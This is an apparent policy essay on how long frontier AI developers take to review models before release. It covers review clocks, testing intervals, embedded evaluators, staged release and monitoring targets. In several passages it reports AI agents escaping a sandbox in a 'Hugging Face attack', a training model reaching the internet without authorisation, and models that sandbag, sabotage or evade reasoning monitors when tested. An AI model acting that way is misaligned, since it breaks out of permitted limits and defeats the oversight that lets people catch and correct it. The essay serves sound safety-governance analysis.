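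Long (2026) raises a more basic doubt in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, concluding that it isn't clear whether safety engineering methods work for advanced AI. Long explains that safety engineers draw a boundary around the system, state the conditions in which they expect it to operate, and then argue that it is safe within those limits. The Hugging Face attack shows how hard this is with a capable agent, which may cross the boundary the argument assumes. Even so, a document that states its assumptions gives a reviewer specific claims to challenge, which a set of test scores does not.

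In November, OpenAI wrote that its new requirements, including safety cases and stronger evidence of aligned behaviour during training, "slow the pace of model releases". This is mildly encouraging, because requirements that never delayed a release would be suspicious. It is evidence that the company is accepting slower releases, but only weak evidence of how much danger the new work prevents.

### Two clocks and a list of open findings

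Outsiders can seldom tell whether a developer's reviews are keeping up with its models. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that developers publish two numbers for each new model generation. The first, time to build, is the time from the start of training until the model is ready for release. The second, time to check, is how long an independent team with full access takes to complete a review it defined before starting.

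The clocks are more useful alongside a count of the developer's review debt. These invented figures show how the three might look for a company whose models arrive faster each time:

| Generation | Days to build | Days to check | Serious findings still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 150 | 30 | 2 |
| Second | 90 | 40 | 5 |
| Third | 50 | 45 | 11 |

By the third generation, a team that reviews one model at a time has five spare days before the next one arrives. The last column is more worrying, because the company is building each model on top of problems it has not understood in the previous one. The completion rule limits this. For example, it might prohibit starting a new training run while a serious finding from the previous model is still open.

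Rosenbacke and colleagues warn that neither clock measures safety, since "a review can be long and inadequate, or short and excellent". They also see no reason why checking must take less time than building, or why equal times should mean that control has been lost. The drug studies support their caution, because the FDA's shortest reviews probably included many of its easiest cases. The clocks can show that checking is falling behind, but someone then has to examine the work itself.

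Publishing the numbers has few drawbacks for a developer, which is much of their appeal. Rosenbacke and colleagues say that it would reveal information about a developer's governance and not its capabilities. This slightly overstates the case, because rivals would learn something from the time a company takes to build a model, but they can already see its release dates.

A developer could easily manipulate both clocks by starting the building clock late or defining the review so narrowly that it ends early. It could also cut its review debt by relabelling serious findings as minor. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that an outside supervisor keep the raw logs and audit a sample of decisions. Until such a supervisor exists, the developer would keep the clocks itself, disclose this, and publish its definitions.

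There is little direct evidence that the clocks would improve anything. The paper's main AI example is the Hugging Face attack, in which engineers saw unauthorised activity in May but did not understand its significance until July. Rosenbacke and colleagues treat this as a reason to record such delays, but do not derive a safe ratio from it. They disclose that three of the four of them work on tools for this kind of decision review, so they have a stake in the idea.

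### Testing before a model reaches the danger line

A model keeps changing during training, so a finding that it is safe holds only for a while. In an early comparison of three companies' safety policies, METR found that they typically called for testing during training and both before and after deployment. The early policies also set specific intervals for testing. OpenAI's first framework required tests at least every time effective compute doubled, according to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum. Effective compute is the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in method.

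Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, required tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute and every three months. Google DeepMind's first framework, from 2024, aimed to test after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. Both companies have since revised these documents, so the numbers are examples and may not reflect current commitments.

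An interval protects people only if the developer reacts before the model becomes dangerous. It needs a warning line below the danger line, with enough room for whatever the model might gain before the next result:

Warning line = danger line − growth before the next test − growth while that test runs − measurement error

Suppose a model becomes dangerous when it can complete 50% of a set of hacking tasks, and its score rises by 8 percentage points each time effective compute doubles. The developer tests after every fourfold increase (two doublings), so the score may rise by 16 points between tests. It may rise another 4 points while the test runs, and the measurement could be 5 points too low. The warning line is then 25% (50 − 16 − 4 − 5). If the developer tests after every doubling instead, the line can be 33%.

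Testing more often therefore also benefits the developer, who can let a model get closer to the danger line before stopping. Anthropic's 2023 policy worked on the same principle. It required tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute but kept a sixfold buffer, so compute could grow by another half while staff ran the tests. OpenAI left a similar margin with Astra by tightening controls before it had confirmed Critical hacking skill.

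A faster schedule can remove the safety margin even if the tests stay the same. Suppose a developer uses the 33% line and tests every three months, the time in which effective compute normally doubles. If it then trains twice as fast, the model gains 16 points between tests and 8 more while the test runs, so the line should fall to 21%. A model that scores 30% would still pass under the old line, but it could cross the danger line before the next result. Scheduling tests by compute reduces this problem compared with scheduling them by date. But a model can also improve through better tools and prompts, which compute doesn't capture, so the safest rule is to set limits on both compute and time and test when the first is reached.

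A low warning line will sometimes stop a safe model, which gives managers a reason to raise the line when a model approaches it. They can avoid a stop less visibly by putting little effort into elicitation, which lowers the model's score. The arithmetic also assumes steady growth and honest results, so it does not protect against a sudden jump in ability or a model that recognises the test and deliberately underperforms.

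### Evaluators who stay inside the company

Outside testers spend part of a short testing window setting up their software and negotiating access. Evaluators who work inside the company can avoid much of this work and can examine checkpoints during training. In September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the same access as employees, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

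Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a METR team had begun to receive such access. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a reprinted Reuters report. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly object to.

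Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access for evaluators, with METR in the highest and SecureBio in the lowest. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.

OpenAI's agreements of November 16 are more limited than Anthropic's with METR. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, six people from Apollo will work at OpenAI for four months, and Transluce has a six-week project. METR's first assessment covers a single large reinforcement learning run. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, though it can report that OpenAI refused to confirm something. None of the four groups has the job of checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules.

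That last gap is serious for a review under time pressure, because an evaluator who studies one training run may learn a great deal about the model and never find out that a manager waived a check to meet the launch date. ITPro quotes OpenAI as saying the agreements support its commitments under the White House accord on superintelligence, and the company describes them as a first phase. Altman's September pledge went further, so it is fair to judge the agreements against that pledge too.

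Standing access takes up staff time and puts trade secrets at risk. Companies can also weaken it by narrowing each project, limiting which employees may talk, or redacting the evidence behind a conclusion. The value of standing access is still mostly inferred. The short investigation of the Hugging Face attack improved with each extra visit to OpenAI's offices, which suggests that a team already on site would do better, but published assessments are needed to show whether embedded evaluators change any decisions.

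### Who pays the reviewers and who can dismiss them

Reviewers need access to information, but they also need to be able to report bad news without losing a job or a contract. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that Anthropic cites bank supervision as a model but leaves out much of what makes it work. A bank can't stop paying a supervisor it dislikes, and the supervisor can take increasingly strong measures, up to issuing an order.

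An independent body would run their version for AI, using a fund that all participating developers pay into. The supervising team would take a concern to a named senior manager, then to the board, then to the independent body, with a time limit at each step. The team could stop a short, published list of actions, such as starting a very large training run or letting agents operate outside a sandbox. The person with the power to stop these actions would not report to the chief executive, and the company could not dismiss them.

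NASA uses a similar test of independence for software that could endanger astronauts. A separate team with its own managers and budget checks it. An AI company could apply the same test to its internal reviewers now by taking decisions about their pay, budget and dismissal away from the people who run the release. The company would lose some efficiency, because separate reviewers may know less about the model and product teams may share less with them.

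OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers shows why the power to dismiss matters. Whether or not OpenAI was justified, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell an evaluator. The stated reason was apparently how the three had shared information during outside safety work. Boise State Public Radio reports that one of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the outside groups that investigated the Hugging Face attack.

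Outside assessors can also have awkward financial ties to the companies they assess. According to thezvi, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire, one of its four outside assessors, for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire's work may well be excellent, but it is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so Goodfire is more like a contractor than a supervisor. Anthropic writes that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. But Reuters notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic still choose their own evaluators.

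Formal independence does not guarantee that a supervisor will act. Swiss regulators had broad powers over Credit Suisse and had raised concerns for years, but they never used their strongest powers before the bank collapsed in 2023. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore propose that supervisors record decisions not to act as well as decisions to stop something.

### When an update is not minor

A full review of every small change would take time that reviewers need for new models, so a lighter review for minor updates is sensible. But developers usually decide which updates are minor, and a company with a launch date has a reason to classify larger changes as minor.

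GPT-6.1 Astra shows the risk of trusting version numbers. It was an apparently small update to GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had begun to release less than a month earlier. According to a Wall Street Journal report that thezvi quotes, the newer model was worse than its predecessor in both of the respects that led OpenAI to withhold it. OpenAI caught this because it had tested the update for alignment as well as skill.

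Small changes can also add up. If each of ten updates raises a model's success rate at some dangerous task by 3%, no single update looks important, but together they raise it by 34%. Reviewers should therefore compare each update with the last version that had a full review, not just with the previous version.

A developer could define an update as minor only if it gives the model no new tools or network access, removes no safeguard and leaves the scores on the main safety tests close to those of the last fully reviewed version. The developer could also require a full review after a set number of lighter ones. OpenAI's rules for the EU partly follow this approach. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI must revise a model's safety report if further training changes the model's capabilities or if new integrations increase the risk.

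### Whether one developer can go first

The obvious objection is that a developer with a binding rule will wait while its rivals launch. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026) reports that OpenAI cited the competitive cost of its September pause as a reason for common standards. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept the objection in part. They ask each developer to publish its clocks and its completion rule now, which does not slow the developer down, and would leave binding stops to an agreement with others.

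Short delays may hurt a lab's competitive position less than the objection to completion rules assumes. In Gan's model of three competing labs, a month's delay reduced a lab's chance of winning by less than two percentage points. The objection is strong against a developer that stops for a year on its own, but weak against one that waits four more days for a retest. A completion rule will mostly cause short delays, unless the checks find a problem so serious that the company ought to stop anyway.

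For longer delays, OpenAI proposed joint limits on November 30. Each time a model was about to cross an agreed level of capability, its developer would have to show that its safeguards were good enough. OpenAI suggested basing the levels partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. A perplexity of eight means the model is as uncertain about what comes next as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. At the first level, developers would have to show that they could still monitor the model reliably.

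This would work like a completion rule for the whole industry, but the measure has problems. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses the gains from step-by-step reasoning. A company could stay within a perplexity limit while its agents became much more capable. Outsiders also can't verify the figures OpenAI has published for its own models, and the proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits.

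A contract could bind a smaller group sooner. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that its stops should take effect only once a set number of developers have signed, so that nobody has to go first. New York's banks did something similar before the US had a central bank, through a clearing house that inspected members when rumours spread and suspended or expelled those that failed inspection. A developer facing a very expensive stop could still leave the agreement or move the work elsewhere. Investors, insurers and cloud providers could make that harder by doing business only with companies that accept supervision.

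A law would bind companies that refuse to sign. Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, called in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* for mandatory national safety requirements based on what a model can do. The company was therefore asking for rules on itself as well as its rivals. But NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI* reports that the international standards OpenAI has proposed would not automatically create mandatory reviews before release. Common definitions would make reviews easier to compare, but a company could still launch with a check unfinished.

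### What the law says about timing

Existing laws mostly set when a developer must report, not how long it must test. Under EU rules, OpenAI has committed to consider at least every six months whether its safety reports on its most capable models need updating. New models can come out faster than that, as when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 less than three months after Opus 4.5. The closest thing to a minimum review period is the EU code's loosely worded 20 business days for outside testing.

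California's frontier AI law requires a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model. The law sets the order of these two events but no minimum time for the tests behind the report. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. Anyone relying on Illinois law may want to check whether it sets a minimum time for testing or only a reporting deadline, because only a minimum testing time protects a review from a faster schedule.

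### A completion rule for one model

The hypothetical coding agent that takes other people's passwords is due to go to the developer's staff on a Friday. Six weeks earlier, before anyone has seen results for the final version, the company publishes this rule:

| Check | Finished when | Owner |
|---|---|---|
| Long-task red-teaming | Testers have spent ten working days on tasks of up to eight hours, and have repeated every failed task after its repair | Head of red-teaming |
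| Hacking test | The final version scores below 25% | Head of capability testing |
| Monitoring test | The monitor catches all 60 password thefts that staff have planted | Head of security |
| Access limits | Testers have tried and failed to reach stored passwords through the agent | Head of IT |

The published rule lists each owner's name and job title. The head of safety review decides whether all four checks are finished. The board's safety committee sets her pay, and only it can dismiss her. An outside evaluator with standing access reads the raw results and can publish a disagreement.

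The 25% limit is the warning line calculated earlier for a model that would become dangerous at 50%. The agent scores 21%, so it passes. Its next hacking test is due when effective compute has quadrupled or after three months, whichever comes first. Planting 60 thefts also leaves a margin, because a monitor that catches all of them probably misses fewer than 5% of similar thefts, whereas one that catches 20 out of 20 could still miss about 14%.

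On the Thursday before launch, the monitor misses four of the 60 thefts. Engineers repair it overnight, but the retest needs three working days. On Friday morning, the other three checks are finished, but the head of safety review marks the monitoring test as unfinished, so the agent stays in its sandbox. She doesn't have to show that the repaired monitor is faulty, and it probably isn't. Staff keep using the previous agent.

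If the retest succeeds, the agent can launch the following Thursday, four working days late. The other three results remain valid because the engineers changed only the monitor. If they had retrained the agent, the red team and the capability testers would also have had to repeat their most important tasks on the new version.

An executive may object that the monitor caught 93% of the thefts and that a competitor launched that morning. The company can lower the standard for its next model, but not for this one. Only the safety committee can make an exception, and it must publish the reason and the names of the members who voted for it. The four missed thefts then go on the list of open findings with an owner and a date, and the agent cannot be released to the public until the monitor passes the test.

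## Limited release and monitoring as substitutes for review time

As a compromise, the executive whose coding agent missed its Friday launch could propose giving it to fifty employees on Friday, having security staff watch it closely, and letting the engineers finish the monitoring test the following week. A developer could similarly argue that it can test less before a public release if it starts with a few users, monitors them and fixes whatever goes wrong.

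Limited release with monitoring is a poor compromise for this agent because the unfinished check is on the monitor that the security staff would rely on. It can be sensible for other models with other unfinished checks.

### What real use can show

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained to work on difficult problems for long periods. During limited internal use, OpenAI saw new kinds of failure that its pre-deployment tests had missed. It paused access, built tests from those failures, improved the model's alignment, and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions before restoring limited access.

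This is good evidence that use reveals flaws that existing tests miss, but weaker evidence for testing less. OpenAI could turn the failures into tests once it knew about them, and more time designing tests might have caught some of them earlier. A limited release makes most sense for flaws that only real use would reveal. If an extra week of testing would have found the flaw, releasing early saves the developer that week but exposes users to the flaw.

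Some harms can be detected only once real people use the model. Williams and Scurrell argue that emotional dependence on a chatbot builds up over months, so a test before release cannot detect it. They also cite the security company CrowdStrike, which reported that attackers had planted malicious prompts in AI tools at more than 90 organisations during 2025. Testers can imitate such attacks but can't predict all of them.

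An early release also helps people who defend computer systems, because a model that finds software flaws lets them repair those flaws sooner. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) makes this argument against long restrictions on access. The argument is strongest when attackers already have a comparable model. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in making it, because the company sees defensive security sales as a critical source of revenue, according to Fortune (2026).

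Replaying past work gives a developer some of the benefit of real use without exposing anyone to the new model, though it can't show what new users will ask for. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, in a simulation using more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol.

### How many people a flaw reaches

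A limited release can replace some review time if staff detect harm quickly, the developer can withdraw access, and no single failure is catastrophic. A small calculation with invented numbers shows why the size of the release matters. Suppose a flaw causes one harmful success per 10,000 user-days, where a user-day is one person using the model for one day, and staff need three days to detect and fix it. Then:

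Expected harmful events = users × days to detect and fix × harmful events per user-day

The developer can expect 0.3 events with 1,000 testers (1,000 × 3 ÷ 10,000) and 300 with a million users. It takes about 30,000 user-days to have a 95% chance of running into the flaw at least once, and the last column of the table shows how long each group would need to reach that total.

| Users | Expected events in three days | Time for a 95% chance of seeing the flaw |
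|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3 | 30 days |
| 10,000 | 3 | 3 days |
| 100,000 | 30 | 7 hours |
| 1,000,000 | 300 | 43 minutes |

Releasing the model to a small group limits the harm, but the flaw takes longer to find. If the developer gives 1,000 people the model for 10 days, there is a 37% chance that nobody runs into the flaw. The developer may then take the lack of reports as a good sign and release the model to a million people.

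Faster detection helps as much as a smaller group. If staff could detect and stop the problem within an hour, a million users would produce about four events instead of 300. But 300 may be too low for a flaw that lets users get around the safeguards. Someone who finds it may post it online, and the rate of harm would then rise while staff are still working on a repair.

A developer can withdraw access to a model it runs on its own computers. Fortune (2026) reports that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department banned foreigners from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and that Anthropic disputed the order but took the models offline. Withdrawal doesn't undo harm already done, however. A criminal who has used a model to find a security flaw still knows about the flaw after losing access.

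### Harms that a small release cannot catch

Another flaw in the model might cause harm only once in 10 million user-days but do 10,000 times as much damage each time. On average, it would do ten times as much harm per day of use as the first flaw. A thousand testers using the model for 30 days would have a 0.3% chance of encountering it. Among a million users, it would appear about every ten days, and the developer would have no warning before the first disaster. For harms such as a deliberately started epidemic or a major attack on a power grid, a developer needs its safety evidence before release.

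A developer can't withdraw a model after publishing its weights. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has a copy can run the model on their own computers. The developer can't see what those people do, make them install a fix or stop them from removing the safeguards. In the example, the three-day period would have no definite end, and even 1,000 users would produce about 37 harmful events a year for as long as they kept using the model.

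A developer could offer a model on its own servers first and publish the weights later. This would reveal some flaws in the original version but very little about what people could do with a modified one. The several weeks of outside review before OpenAI published gpt-oss were therefore worthwhile, because the company could not correct a mistake afterwards. A thief who copies a closed model's weights creates the same problem. OpenAI protects Astra's checkpoints by encrypting them and restricting access.

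The early users may also differ from the public. Developers choose trusted partners who are unlikely to misuse a model, so a month without incidents among them is weak evidence of what criminals would do with it. Trusted partners also differ from ordinary users. Williams and Scurrell point out that a prompt a security researcher recognises as manipulation may look like ordinary conversation to a child.

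### GPT-5.6: 13 days of limited access

In June 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 to a small group before anyone else. This was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The request came out of talks with the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and was motivated by concern about hacking. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that Sam Altman told staff the government would approve access "customer by customer".

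The government had no settled process for this. Earlier that month, President Trump had ordered federal agencies to set up a framework that would let companies voluntarily give the government access to powerful models for up to 30 days before a wider release, but the agencies had not finished it.

The limited phase began on June 26 with around 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI released the model publicly on July 9, so the phase lasted 13 days, or nine weekdays. Before the public release, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation ran additional tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions.

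Before the preview, OpenAI had already used more than 700,000 GPU hours on an automated search for universal jailbreaks, which are attacks that get around a model's safeguards in many different situations. The preview therefore did not replace all earlier testing, and outside experts continued red-teaming while it ran. OpenAI also wanted to learn whether the safeguards blocked legitimate work, and customers are well placed to find that out.

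The preview was less suited to finding rare harm. If the companies had 1,000 users between them, which is a guess, they would have had a 73% chance of encountering a flaw that appears once in 10,000 user-days. They used the model through Codex and OpenAI's programming interface (API), so OpenAI could learn little from the preview about how people would use it in ChatGPT. The preview also could not have shown the danger of running GPT-5.6 Sol without its hacking filters, which OpenAI did in the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack two days after the public launch.

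Nobody clearly took responsibility for ending the limited phase. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cites a source who said the administration had given OpenAI its approval. A White House official denied this, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release. OpenAI said it had limited access at the government's request and did not want such a process to become the long-term default. If each side treats the decision as the other's, neither has to explain why 13 days of limited release was enough.

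### GPT-6 Astra: days for most customers, weeks for security work

On September 3, OpenAI released Astra first to businesses in Daybreak, its program for approved users. Paying ChatGPT subscribers and API customers would follow "over the coming days", according to the launch announcement quoted in Willison's *GPT‑6 Astra* (2026). Hindustan Times' *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 astra model with cyber guardrails* reports that both groups got a version with safeguards against its most advanced hacking capabilities.

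Only a small group of "alpha testers" had full access to those capabilities. Fortune reports that the group included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, but OpenAI declined to name the organisations. OpenAI planned to extend advanced security work to Daybreak Blue, the program's tier for defenders, next. Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model* describes that tier as a way to use general-purpose models for work such as analysing malware and reviewing code. A second tier, Daybreak Red, offers models specially trained to find flaws and check whether attackers could exploit them.

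On November 5, nine weeks after Astra's launch, OpenAI introduced *GPT‑6 Cyber*, a model for security researchers, and invited them to apply through Daybreak. The company trained it to find exploitable flaws while staying within limits that the researchers set. Most paying customers were due to get Astra within days of the launch, while OpenAI was still widening access for security work two months later. That order is sensible if the safeguards on the ordinary version hold.

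The restriction depends heavily on those safeguards, because the model that ordinary customers use still has the hacking skill. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused most but not all disguised requests for forbidden help, so the other filters have to stop the rest. A determined attacker can also try many times. OpenAI applies stricter refusals to accounts it considers high-risk, but it has to identify those accounts first.

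OpenAI soon came under pressure to widen access faster. Altman called the rollout "messy" on September 4, after customers went without a model their plan was supposed to include, according to Notebookcheck. OpenAI had already promised paying users an extra reset of their usage limits for each day they waited. This was fair to customers, but it meant OpenAI had to compensate them for every extra day of caution. OpenAI also attributed the staged rollout partly to a shortage of computing capacity, so a slow rollout isn't necessarily a sign of careful review.

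OpenAI also required Astra to pass alignment tests and then go through a period of limited internal use before staff could use it widely as a coding agent. OpenAI based its monitoring of customers' use on what it learned internally. This is the best use of a limited stage, because the results changed the safeguards for the next one.

### How fast OpenAI expects to respond

In August 2026 OpenAI published response targets for its internal monitoring. It aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system flagging worrying activity. Staff then have another 30 minutes to clear a serious alarm or pause the activity. SecurityWeek describes the pause as required, which is slightly stronger than OpenAI's wording.

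Monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run a model, so a developer with a fixed supply of computing power could do about 17% less of the monitored work. A company short of capacity therefore has a reason to monitor less.

These are OpenAI's own targets and estimates. The first 30 minutes start when the system flags the activity, so they exclude any time before it was noticed. The targets cover unauthorised behaviour by models in training, testing and internal use, not how quickly OpenAI would stop a criminal using ChatGPT.

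To catch some of the harm that its first detectors miss, OpenAI sends a random 5% of unflagged traffic to a second, more thorough reviewer. If each unflagged harmful action had an independent 5% chance of selection, it would take about 14 such actions for the chance that at least one is selected to exceed 50%. This sampling is useful against common problems but offers little protection against a single catastrophic act.

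When OpenAI replayed the Hugging Face attack, the new monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox. BusinessToday's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes a more convincing live case from September, in which a model in training reached the internet, the monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. But both accounts come from OpenAI, and a later review found other cases of unauthorised internet access that nobody had noticed at the time.

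Detection is only part of the three days in the example. After the September case, OpenAI took up to 11 days to strengthen its systems before it resumed training. It could wait because no customers depended on that training. Stopping a model that millions of people use would be much harder, so OpenAI relies on stopping individual customer tasks. OpenAI says that when its misalignment monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or Codex, it may ask the user to review the action before continuing, while a task in the API stops. A user in a hurry may approve an action without understanding it.

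Newer models may also be harder to monitor. OpenAI found that Astra controls its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol did and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform, and sometimes commit sabotage, without being detected. OpenAI stresses that these results come mostly from tests in which the model was told to hide, and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often overall. But thezvi reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, evaded monitoring of its reasoning even better in some tests. If this continues, monitoring will become a weaker substitute for testing.

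Outside checks of the monitoring have only begun, though METR and Redwood Research have already found one way that agents could have avoided it. ITPro reports that METR will assess alignment and monitoring, and that Apollo will examine whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect a model secretly working against its developers. Their reports were still to come in November. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that Andrew Freedman of the AI safety group Fathom thought OpenAI's effort looked genuine but said whether it lasted would depend on market pressure.

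### Signs that the release stages were rushed

A developer can shorten the stages of a release as well as the tests before it. For example, it may cut a limited phase planned for six weeks down to two and still call the release staged.

The clearest sign is that access widens on a set date regardless of what has happened by then. With GPT-5.6, OpenAI announced what it wanted to learn from the preview and said that general release would follow "in the coming weeks", but it named no result that had to come first. Its plan for Astra's hacking capabilities gave the order in which groups would get access, but no test that each stage had to pass. OpenAI may have had such criteria internally. An outsider who wants to judge a staged release should ask to see the criteria and ask whether the company wrote them before the stage began.

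Reviewers should also know whether the developer has ever returned a model to an earlier stage. OpenAI did this when it paused internal access to its long-running model, fixed the problems and restored access only in part. The pause affected employees, so it would have been easier than withdrawing a product from paying customers. A developer that has never reversed a stage should at least be able to show how it would withdraw access and how long that would take.

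For the coding agent that takes other people's passwords, the company could write its release stages like this once the monitor has passed its test:

| Who has the agent | Access widens when | Access narrows when |
|---|---|---|
| 50 employees | They have used it for 1,500 user-days with no password theft | It takes any password, or the monitor stops working |
| All 3,000 employees | They have used it for 30,000 user-days and no serious finding is open | It takes any password, or staff miss the response target for an alert |
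| 1,000 outside customers | They have used it for 30,000 user-days, and the group includes beginners as well as security experts | It causes any serious harm, or a way around its safeguards spreads |

Suppose a remaining flaw leads the agent to take a password once in 500 user-days. If 50 employees use the agent for 30 working days in the first stage, the resulting 1,500 user-days give a 95% chance of seeing the flaw. If executives end the stage after ten days, the chance falls to 63%. Starting with 150 employees would keep it at 95% in ten days, but would expose more people to the flaw. This works only if the flaw can appear on any day of use. If it appears only after the agent has worked on one project for three weeks, the first stage has to last at least three weeks however many employees take part.
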